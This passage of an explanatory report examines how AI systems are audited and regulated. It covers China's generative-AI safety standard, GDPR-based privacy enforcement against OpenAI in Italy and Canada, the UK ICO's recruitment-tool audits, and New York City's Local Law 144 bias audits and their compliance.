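The standard recommends classifiers and keywords both for filtering the data and for checking it afterwards. A company could easily remove everything its classifier flags, run the same classifier as the test, and get a nearly perfect score whatever the classifier missed. The manual check would then be the only real test, and it has the looser limit.

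Neither check is suited to finding rare material. If one item in a million is of a particular kind, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about a thousand of them, but a sample of 4,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of including any (1 − 0.999999⁴⁰⁰⁰). Assessors would need to sample about three million items to have a 95% chance of finding one. The software's 10% sample would include about a hundred, but even if the software recognised them all, the pass rate would hardly change.

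The rule on personal information has the opposite problem, because it tolerates no violations. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information that the company had no right to use, a sample of 4,000 would include at least one such item 98% of the time. Ordinary web text is full of names, so almost any large web corpus should fail if the rule is read literally. Chinese companies do release chatbots, so assessors probably take a broad view of the "other circumstances" in which the law allows personal information to be used.

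A model can pass the test of its answers even if it responds unacceptably to 100 of 1,000 questions. However, assessors test the model's direct output, before any filters in the finished product, which makes the test stricter. The standard also encourages companies to train their models on banks of risky questions. If those overlap with the test questions, a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

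### Political aims and privacy aims

The required sizes of the question banks suggest that China puts political and discrimination risks ahead of privacy and commercial ones. A bank must have at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each privacy or commercial one. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for privacy.

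A company also cannot pass by having its model refuse all political questions, because the questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Its answers to these must be acceptable.

Data protection authorities instead aim to protect the people whose information a company uses. If a named person criticises the government in a forum post, a Chinese assessor might mark the post as harmful to the national image, whoever wrote it. A European authority would ask what entitled the developer to use a post that reveals someone's political opinions, but would not object to the criticism itself. Removing the name would resolve most of the European authority's concern but not the Chinese assessor's political objection.

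The Chinese and EU systems overlap. The Chinese standard requires consent or another legal ground for personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records. EU law makes it easier in some ways to use personal data without consent.

### The legal test in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to keep the data accurate, and to let people see, correct or in some cases erase what it holds about them. Asking everyone on the internet for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on another legal basis, "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use personal data if its reasons are good enough and the effect on people is acceptable.

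The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, set out how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because national authorities did not yet share a position. The board describes three steps. Suppose, for example, that a developer copies a gardening forum to train a chatbot.

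The developer first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to assist users qualifies. Next, the developer has to show that it needs the data and that no less intrusive method would do. If it could remove the forum members' names and still train an equally good model, it should. Finally, an authority weighs the developer's interest against the members' interests and considers whether members could reasonably expect this use of their posts. What they could expect may depend on the forum's privacy settings, or on whether they know their posts are public.

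A developer can improve its position at this last step by doing more than the law requires, for example by letting people opt out before training starts or by leaving time between collecting the data and using it. The board sets no numerical limit on personal data, so authorities have to judge each case.

The developer could also argue that the finished model is anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to running it. The board rejects this as a general assumption. An authority should accept the claim only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of the model is insignificant, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. It should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use. To decide, it reviews the developer's documentation, including evidence of how well the model resists attacks.

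### Italy: a fine that a court annulled

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media. It continued its investigation with written questions and a hearing.

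In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run six months of public-awareness advertising. It concluded that OpenAI had not reported the data breach, identified a legal basis for training on personal data, or told people enough about this use of their data, and that it had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also not run the earlier campaign.

A Rome court annulled the whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026, without considering whether the company had broken the law. The GDPR assigns cross-border cases to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary and became the lead authority.

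The Garante argued that this change did not affect violations that were already complete. The court disagreed, ruling that an authority that has not yet adopted its final decision must hand over the case if a lead authority emerges elsewhere. Other European authorities had done this with their OpenAI files.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe. The annulment leaves open whether OpenAI's training was lawful, a question that is now up to the Irish authority to pursue. The annulment also lets companies move a case to another country by opening an office there before the final decision. The court did not find that OpenAI had intended this.

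Ireland's record of collecting fines makes some critics pessimistic. The advocacy group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large technology companies. Billions of euros in fines are still under appeal, so the figure reflects slow courts as well as any reluctance to enforce. In the Italian case, the emergency ban probably achieved more than the fine, since OpenAI promised changes within weeks of the ban.

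### The United Kingdom: audits by consent

From August 2023 to May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) proactively audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, all of which had agreed to take part. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) explains that the auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The audits covered tools that find, screen and assess candidates but excluded generative AI.

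The auditors had internal documents, so they could find problems that no outsider would have seen. One company, which the ICO calls Organisation A, had built a large database of potential candidates from networking sites and data sellers. The company promised in its privacy notice to keep profiles for only one year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. It had also tried to separate its training and testing data but could not clearly show that it kept them apart. A tool can look more accurate than it is if the same people appear in both sets.

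Another provider had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient about this because the tool gave only rough grades in limited areas and recruiters could correct them. The ICO would usually not accept that standard for a tool that makes decisions on its own.

Almost all the providers had trained and tested their tools on candidates' information that they already held from recruiters, usually after removing or disguising names. They often could not show that this use was compatible with their original purpose for collecting the information. Some also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check the tools for bias. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for that purpose and found that companies often lacked a lawful basis for making them.

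The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. It is less clear how much the companies then changed. The ICO's press release (2024) states that the ICO confirmed companies had implemented its recommendations, but it also quotes one company as still working on its changes. The full report states only that the ICO followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards" implementing the recommendations.

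The ICO next spoke with more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily. Its *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) states that this was "not an audit or investigation". The ICO concluded that many employers probably let software make significant decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and lacked some of the safeguards that the law requires in such cases. The ICO's *Key findings* acknowledges that the overall conclusion was the same as in 2024, that more work is necessary to respect people's rights.

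Because the companies cooperated, the ICO could examine their files and give specific advice. But the companies had volunteered, so they may have been better than average. The ICO also did not name them in its report, so a job candidate could not use it to find out whether a particular tool had passed.

### Canada: four regulators and three conclusions

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023 after someone complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. A month later the commissioner replaced it with a broader one, run jointly with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The provincial authorities can issue orders, but the federal commissioner can only make recommendations.

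The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists the methods used in the investigation. Officials obtained long written answers through OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees in San Francisco, Gatineau and online, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users for about six months. The list does not include examining the training data, so the regulators relied on OpenAI's own account and internal test results for much of what they learned about it.

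In May 2026, Canadian privacy regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far too much data for it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the pre-training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from publicly accessible web pages. Social media and discussion forums contain health details, political views, information about children and false claims about people. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented by posting publicly. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators replied that almost nobody at the time would have expected a company to train a model on their posts.

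The same three regulators also found that OpenAI had broken the rules on accuracy. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had not measured how often they gave false information about people. The regulators could establish this without access to the training data, just by asking for such a test and learning that none existed.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but now uses a tool to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal information before training. It also promised clearer notices, more readable copies of users' data and quarterly progress reports to the regulators.

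The four regulators then disagreed about whether this was enough:

- The federal commissioner considers the case conditionally resolved, partly because the new filter reduces the amount of personal information and partly because people now know more about AI training.
- Alberta and British Columbia find that OpenAI has not obtained valid consent for scraped data and cannot obtain it under their laws. Even so, they joined the shared recommendations and are monitoring OpenAI's promises.
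- Quebec considers the problems with consent and data retention unresolved and may still issue orders.

The Alberta and British Columbia regulators concluded that OpenAI's models lack a legal foundation in their provinces, but ChatGPT remains available there. None of the four regulators announced a fine or an order with the findings. The federal commissioner's reasoning is also awkward, since it lets a practice become more acceptable simply because companies have done it long enough for people to expect it.

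### Why deletion is difficult

In principle, European authorities have a much stronger remedy. The EDPB confirms that an authority can order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it used unlawfully or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, which depends on the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of the remedy. An authority can also consider that the developer could retrain the model.

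A company can delete a person's entry from a customer database, but a trained model has no such entry. Many documents change the same weights, and nobody has a reliable way to find and subtract one document's contribution. The surest method is to train a new model without the document, but ordering a company to do this for every person who asks would be hard to justify as proportionate.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. Instead, it puts a person's details on a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from displaying them, and filters them out of future training data. The blocklist leaves the model's weights unchanged. It would be of little use for a model that people can download, because they could run the model without the blocklist.

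Before adding someone to the list, OpenAI has to verify that the information is about them. This may be impossible if the person has a common name and the data includes no email address or phone number for them. When such a person asks to see their data, OpenAI tells them only whether their name appears in it. The people who are hardest to identify therefore get the least help, though they may face less risk.

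OpenAI also argued that its models do not store copies of the text they learned from. This bears on the technical difficulty but does not settle the legal question in Europe, because the EDPB's test is whether someone can get personal data out of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its models sometimes output such data.

The choice of remedy also matters to companies that build on someone else's model. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects them to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, especially if a court or authority has already found a violation. But if the developer can show that it made the model anonymous, the original violation should not affect later use. An authority can still punish the developer for the training, but the developer may keep much of what it gained.

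Long investigations further weaken deletion as a remedy. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so by the time the Canadian regulators published their findings, deleting the two models would have changed little for ChatGPT's users. OpenAI still keeps old training datasets as a "historical benchmark". It has promised to show the regulators that future datasets it retains for this purpose will not be used to develop new models.

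## Statistical bias audits of hiring tools

Privacy regulators learn about an AI company mainly from its documents and staff. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires auditors to count how many applicants of each sex and race get past an automated hiring tool. The auditor needs only a record of who applied and how the tool rated them, not the tool's training data or code.

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results, which few large companies appear to have done.

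### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) set out the calculations. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor works out a selection rate for each group, which is the number of people who advance divided by the number who applied. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women.

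Some tools only produce scores, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median.

Either way, the auditor then divides each group's rate by the most successful group's rate to get the impact ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

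The auditor makes these comparisons for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Black women or Hispanic men. A tool that favoured White women over White men, and Black men over Black women, might show similar overall results for men and women.

The city's rules illustrate this with made-up figures for a CV-screening tool. No sex or race on its own has an impact ratio below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Only 17 of them applied, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

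A high selection rate can be bad for applicants. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, had auditors examine its plagiarism detector. The detector "selects" the people it suspects of cheating. If such a tool flagged 10% of men and 5% of women, the women would have an impact ratio of 0.5 but would be better off.

### Whom the calculations omit

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate. In the city's CV-screening example, the auditor could omit Native American women, Native American men and Pacific Islander women, as well as Native Americans as a whole.

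Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this exempts some of the people the law should protect. They work at Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits. Native American women and men each make up about 0.1% of New Yorkers, according to the census figures they cite. They also count multiracial people among the groups the law excludes, which overstates the problem somewhat. Multiracial people make up about 3.4% of the city, so if applicants resembled the population, an auditor could omit them only after splitting them by sex.

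The auditor also excludes everyone whose sex or race is unknown and reports only how many there are. Auditors may not guess sex or race from names or other clues. This rule avoids the unreliable guesses that the ICO criticised in British recruitment tools, but it can exclude many people from the calculation.

The law does not require any figures on age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues, who found that industry lobbying helped keep such characteristics out. The law also does not cover people who never apply, so software that an employer uses to search a database of CVs and invite promising people to apply needs no audit, even if it invites mostly men.

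### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

Most people in the field interpret impact ratios using the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which just meets the threshold. If one fewer had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

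The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces much of US workplace discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that it ignores sample size. If a tool treated men and women identically and selected 45% of each on average, two groups of 100 would still differ by ten or more selections about 18% of the time. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,600 of 10,000 women advanced, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but the ratio of 0.92 would be well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

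Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. New York City tells employers that they do not have to stop using a tool if its audit seems to show a disparate impact. Employers must still obey general anti-discrimination laws, which another agency or a court would enforce.

In the city's second hypothetical example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic men, 75% scored above the median, compared with 25% of the Asian women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. White applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish these results, keep using the tool and comply fully with the audit requirement. Lam and colleagues would hardly call such a review an audit, because it ends without a pass or fail.

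### What missing data can hide

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they asked what would happen if every unknown applicant belonged to it. At worst the tool selected none of them, and at best it selected all of them:

- lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)
- highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

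Here, "selected" and "applicants" count only the people known to belong to the group. The researchers calculated impact ratios by dividing these rates by the reported rate of the most selected group, which they held constant.

Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/200 = 0.2, if none were selected, to 140/200 = 0.7, if all were. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. At 1.4, women would be the most selected group, and the men's ratio would be 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The same published figures are therefore compatible with a violation of the four-fifths rule against either sex.

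All of this assumes that the unknown applicants belong to a single group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. The resulting range does not cover every possibility. If 77 of the unknown applicants were women the tool rejected and 23 were men it selected, the women's ratio would be 0.38. A different mixture could raise it to 1.83.

A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same gender split as the known ones, with 50 women and 50 men. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be between 0.53 and 1.2. The range is still wide because the number of unknown applicants who advanced is unreported.

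Small groups are the worst affected. In the city's CV-screening example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The table applies the single-group assumption to the city's figures, supposing that all 250 gave neither their sex nor their race.

| Group | Known applicants | Selected | Reported impact ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
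| Asian | 616 | 302 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.33 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

With fewer than one applicant in ten unknown, the finding for women is fairly secure, while the one for Native Americans says almost nothing.

### What 116 published audits contain

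Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the team of six spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports gave results for 116 combinations of a tool and a job, and the team counts each combination as one audit. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that has filed its own complaint about hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

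In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and low ratios occurred independently, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The researchers treated each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of the sets included a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest of the sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern, roughly as expected if some of the low ratios came from chance in small groups.

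Missing data was a much bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose data was known. Where the auditor disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to the group being measured. The share fell to 28% if they resembled the applicants whose data was known.

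The 70% mostly measures how much data is missing. It shows that most of these results cannot rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, but it is not the share of results that hide discrimination, because the same calculation would often allow a ratio well above 1. The 28% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers' literature review suggested that people who withhold their sex or race differ from those who disclose them.

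A vendor can pool records from all the employers that use its tool, even if the jobs differ. An employer can publish the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose a large employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 at the small employer but 0.94 in the pooled data, and both employers can publish the pooled ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

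An auditor who decides that there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit can use test data instead. The city has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the researchers could not classify the other 9%. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough random scores, the average is about the same for every group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. In another report, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

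Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same calculations, with no disclosure to readers. The researchers call these "silent duplicates". All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooled data could be an innocent explanation, but a job applicant comparing two employers may be looking at the same numbers twice. The 116 audits therefore provide fewer than 116 independent pieces of evidence.

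Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the most successful group is always in the denominator. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because DCI combined its data in a way that sometimes put another group in the denominator. Another report appears to have compared every group with the most selected group above the 2% threshold, so a smaller group with a higher rate had a ratio above 1.

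Some companies drew much stronger conclusions than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

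### What an impact ratio cannot show

If an employer picked applicants by lottery, a large enough sample would give impact ratios close to 1, and the audit would not reveal that the tool was useless. A typing test for typists might produce a low ratio and still be a sensible way to hire. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under US civil rights law is whether any given screening device measures what the job requires. To answer it, an auditor would need to know how well the people the tool selected went on to do the job, and ideally how well those it rejected would have done, but Local Law 144 requires neither kind of evidence.

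An impact ratio also does not show why groups differ. In the example with 50 men and 40 women, the tool may have lowered women's scores for career breaks, or more of the men who applied may have had the required licence. These causes would need different remedies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a tool that does not use race can still use something closely related to it, such as the languages a person speaks. They recommend changing one characteristic of an applicant, keeping the rest the same, and testing how the tool responds. Researchers now test language models this way.

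An impact ratio based on the median score can miss disparities at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The official impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the women's ratio is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues consider the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

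Screening is also only one step in hiring, so counting who received a high ranking doesn't show who got a job. An employer may have filtered the applicants before the tool ranked them, and managers may ignore the ranking or add their own prejudices in interviews. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that in their own audits, decisions before and after the model often had significant effects on the outcome.

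The published audits also give little information about the conditions under which their figures hold. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. Many audits also omitted the tool's version number, so when results changed between 2023 and 2024, readers could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or a different set of people had applied.

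### Why count anyway

With all these gaps, one might conclude that the impact ratio is worthless. It does have some real advantages, though.

An auditor needs only each applicant's sex, race and result to calculate the impact ratio, and the arithmetic takes minutes. Most other fairness measures require knowing the "correct" answers, which in hiring would mean who deserved to advance. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept that the city chose the impact ratio partly because it avoids the need for this information. They also say that their software can do the job for a fraction of the price of a manual audit, but they sell that software.

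Counting real applicants can also reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. An auditor who reads the code has to guess which features might cause trouble, but a low ratio shows up whatever the cause. The vendor cannot easily dismiss the result by saying the software is too complicated to explain or never uses race.

A common formula should also make tools comparable, though for now it does so only roughly because auditors choose different data and sometimes different denominators. Those problems are much easier to fix than a disagreement about what fairness means.

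The method comes from decades-old US employment law. A hiring practice can be illegal under that law if it has a "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages a group even though it appears neutral. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how such cases have traditionally worked under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The applicants first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the applicants have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An impact ratio is at most evidence for the first step.

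### The federal rules behind the method

The federal government has been withdrawing its support for this approach. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger reports, the office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to consider race. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

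This is a serious objection to a legal standard based on a ratio, since the easiest way to raise a low ratio may be to adjust scores by race. It is a weaker objection to Local Law 144, which doesn't penalize any result. But the office also wants applicants to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. If courts agree, a ratio pooled from many employers will be weak evidence against any one of them.

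Burrows defends disparate-impact law, arguing that it protects qualified workers of all backgrounds and is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring. The city's "culture fit" example shows that White applicants can be the group with a low ratio.

The rules that the New York audits draw on are also changing. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, in which large companies list their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would only make discrimination harder to prove.

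TrustList, a British site that covers human resources, reports in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* that the commission voted the same day to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. NPR mentions only the vote on reporting, but the second vote fits the commission's agenda, which the National Law Review had described as projecting final action on the guidelines in November and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC stated there that its decision would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Title VII itself still allows disparate-impact claims, although Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a case on disparate-impact liability that could affect employment law.

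The New York calculation should still work without the four-fifths rule, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules and never used the four-fifths threshold. Readers of the audits will have less official guidance on what counts as a low ratio. The end of the EEO-1 report may cause more trouble, because Local Law 144 requires a comparison of the categories that employers must report under federal law, and soon there may be none. A court could read the law as meaning the categories that existed when the city passed it, but the city would be safer listing them itself.

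### What auditors and researchers would change

Some of the proposed fixes are simple. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to calculate how often the tool selected people of unknown sex or race, and to publish a range for each impact ratio. Suppose 45 of the 100 unknown applicants in the example had advanced. If all 100 were women, the women's rate would be 85/200, and their impact ratio would be 0.85. If the auditor didn't know how many had advanced, the ratio under the same assumption could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The vendor already has this count, so reporting it would take almost no extra work.

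They also recommend that audits cover more groups, such as older and disabled applicants, and explain where the data came from and how the auditor combined it. Auditors should have wider access, ideally enough to run their own tests on the system. If auditors announce that a tool has passed, the law should provide guidelines for deciding that.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would restrict the data to the last 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York, because some published audits include population figures that do not resemble the city's. They would also abolish the 2% rule. Each proposal is reasonable, but the two conflict. Restricting the data would leave fewer applicants, and the smallest groups would contain so few people that each decision would change their ratios sharply. The range that Gerchick and colleagues propose would have to reflect chance as well as missing data.

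The auditors' use of census data is more debatable. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare the people their clients hire with the city's population in the census, and they would like regulators to set benchmarks too. But the population differs from the pool of qualified applicants. An employer of nurses, for example, will not receive applications from a cross-section of New Yorkers. A census-based target would also invite the constitutional objection that the Justice Department has raised.

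Their proposal for checking the data seems more valuable. Auditors now generally have to trust the records a client supplies, and a dishonest client could leave out the months or jobs with the worst results. The two auditors suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and examine them in full, working with each system's developer and auditor to run it and see whether the data matches what the tool does. Companies would have a reason to supply honest data because any of them could be chosen, and the city would not have to repeat every audit.

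## Compliance with the New York bias-audit law and its enforcement

Random inspections of audited tools would reach only the employers that commission audits. Few New York employers appear to commission them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many are required to.

### A search of 391 employers

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use a covered tool to publish an audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports what 155 Cornell University students found that autumn when they checked whether employers were doing either.

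The students took part for extra credit in a lecture course. After an hour's training, they searched as a motivated job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the documents the students submitted.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
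| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both.

The sample leans towards professional jobs because it drew mainly on companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search for published audits, so the overall rate of 5% may be too high even for this kind of employer. The figure for notices could be too low, because the law lets employers send the notice to applicants individually and the students did not apply for any jobs.

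### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The researchers found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but they do not conclude that those employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one.

If no audit can be found on a retailer's website, the retailer may not use a hiring tool at all, or it may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. It may not know about the law, or it may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them on a page that nobody can find. The researchers' seventh explanation is that the retailer sent notice to applicants individually. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation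 applies.

This also makes the compliance rate impossible to calculate. If 5% of employers used covered tools, a 5% publication rate could mean that everyone complied. If half of employers used them, the same publication rate would mean that nine in ten of those covered were breaking the law. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but no one has reliably counted the employers that use it, or how many use it in a way the law covers.

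The researchers questioned the employers through emails sent by the advocacy group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The replies do not show whether the 23 were right about being exempt.

Some employers may be hiding bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with low impact ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. Weaker evidence comes from comparing the published reports with what auditors said about the market. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths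 rule. The comparison is limited because one low ratio among dozens is enough to violate the rule.

An employer can have a good financial reason to hide a bad audit. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. The law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, and the researchers argue that such a case could cost far more than the fines. The case they cite does not support this, because iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum yearly fine for one violation. But an employer that expects no fine would still save money by not publishing the audit.

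### What auditors said about their work

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), examines the same law from the auditors' side. The researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They had invited 42, partly through their own networks, and some auditors with published reports declined. Some of the researchers had also commented on the city's draft rules as members of civil society groups. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of problems auditors met, but they can't reliably establish how common each problem was.

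Most interviewees liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which is usually awful, but "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better."

Their main complaint was about the definition of a covered tool, because whether software "substantially assists" a decision depends on how much weight the employer gives it. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and two other criteria 30% each, needs an audit. An employer using the same software doesn't need one if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule anyone.

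Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally considered the law too broad. Civil society groups wanted the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it. Interviewees who knew the drafting history said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The definition also leaves out software whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person chooses them in order to discriminate.

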